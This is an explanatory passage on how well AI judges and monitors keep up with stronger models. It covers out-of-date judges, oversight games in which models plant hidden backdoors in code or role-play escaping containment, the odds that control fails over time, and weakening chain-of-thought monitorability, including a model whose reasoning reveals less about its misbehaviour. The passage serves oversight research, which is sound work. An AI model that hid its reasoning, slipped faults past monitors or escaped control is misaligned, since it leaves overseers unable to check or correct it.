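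A judge may do worse on answers from stronger generators because it is out of date or because the new answers are harder to judge. Retraining can fix only the first problem. With one training method, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.5 points on stronger generators and gained 7.0 from retraining, so being out of date seems to explain the whole drop. With another method, it lost 4.1 points and retraining recovered only 0.3.

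Developers can update existing judges for each new generator instead of training new ones from scratch. In a smaller test, Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on newer answers, which cut the drops from 5.5 points to 2.9, from 1.6 to 0.4, and from 3.2 to 0.8. Judges trained only on the newer answers also remained usable on older ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they replaced.

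These results apply to judges that developers train for the job. A general-purpose model with a good prompt has no such training to become outdated, but its prompt and acceptance threshold may. For example, Iyengar found that a stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often at a fixed threshold. Updating either a judge or a threshold requires labelled answers from the new generator, which are easy to get in mathematics but much harder to get for open-ended work.

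### Oversight across a wider gap

If a judge stays the same size while generators grow, the gap in ability between them widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as this happens. They set up four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, played them with many pairs of models, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

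1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then fitted lines showing how each rating depends on a model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers.

They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability because its role is easier, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. A model 400 points more capable than its overseer cancels that advantage, so overseeing it in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. In two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of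 the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed is 56%, so stages help only a little in this case.

The table gives the estimated success rates when the strongest model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer has to | Success rate | Which role gains more from extra ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
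| Mafia | find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | notice a deliberate hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | contain an AI in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Overseer |

A judge that guesses would score 50% in debate, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. In all four games, the rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

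These results are the best quantitative support for larger judges, and the last column shows where a larger judge is likely to help. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not more persuasive overall. In the code game, more capable overseers were only slightly better at finding faults. More capable opponents won more often, but mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. Among the faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to notice than those from weaker models.

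Oversight also has to succeed repeatedly. If control fails permanently with probability p in each period, Engels and colleagues give the chance that it lasts n periods as (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% a month, that chance falls below half in just under six years. At the failure rates in the table, it would fall to about half or less after a single period.

But the games are much simpler than real oversight. The opponents were prompted to misbehave, and role-playing an escape is different from carrying one out. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Each game also used one basic procedure for the overseer, so the results don't show how much of a 400-point gap a better procedure could close.

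### What the judge can see

A judge's access to evidence can matter more than its size. A small judge with a reference answer can outperform a much larger one, and a monitor may similarly benefit from seeing the reasoning an agent writes as it works. If an agent deletes a file, its reasoning may show whether the user asked for that or the agent misread its instructions, which even a large judge would have to guess if it saw only the deletion.

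AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of that evidence is written reasoning, which models are starting to need less. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

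One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems any earlier model in the tests could solve would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and mathematics problems are only a stand-in for planning. Still, a model that can do that much work without writing it out leaves a judge of any size less to read.

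Researchers at OpenAI expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models which are better at predicting text after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

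In the system card, or safety document, released with its Astra model, OpenAI reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan yet, although the company is investing more in other methods.

One alternative is to read the generator's activations, as Gulati and Wunder's probe did. This requires access to the generator's internals, which an open-weight judge doesn't provide. Developers have this access to their own models, but customers and outside auditors of closed models usually don't, so even the largest judge they can buy has to work mostly from outputs and actions.
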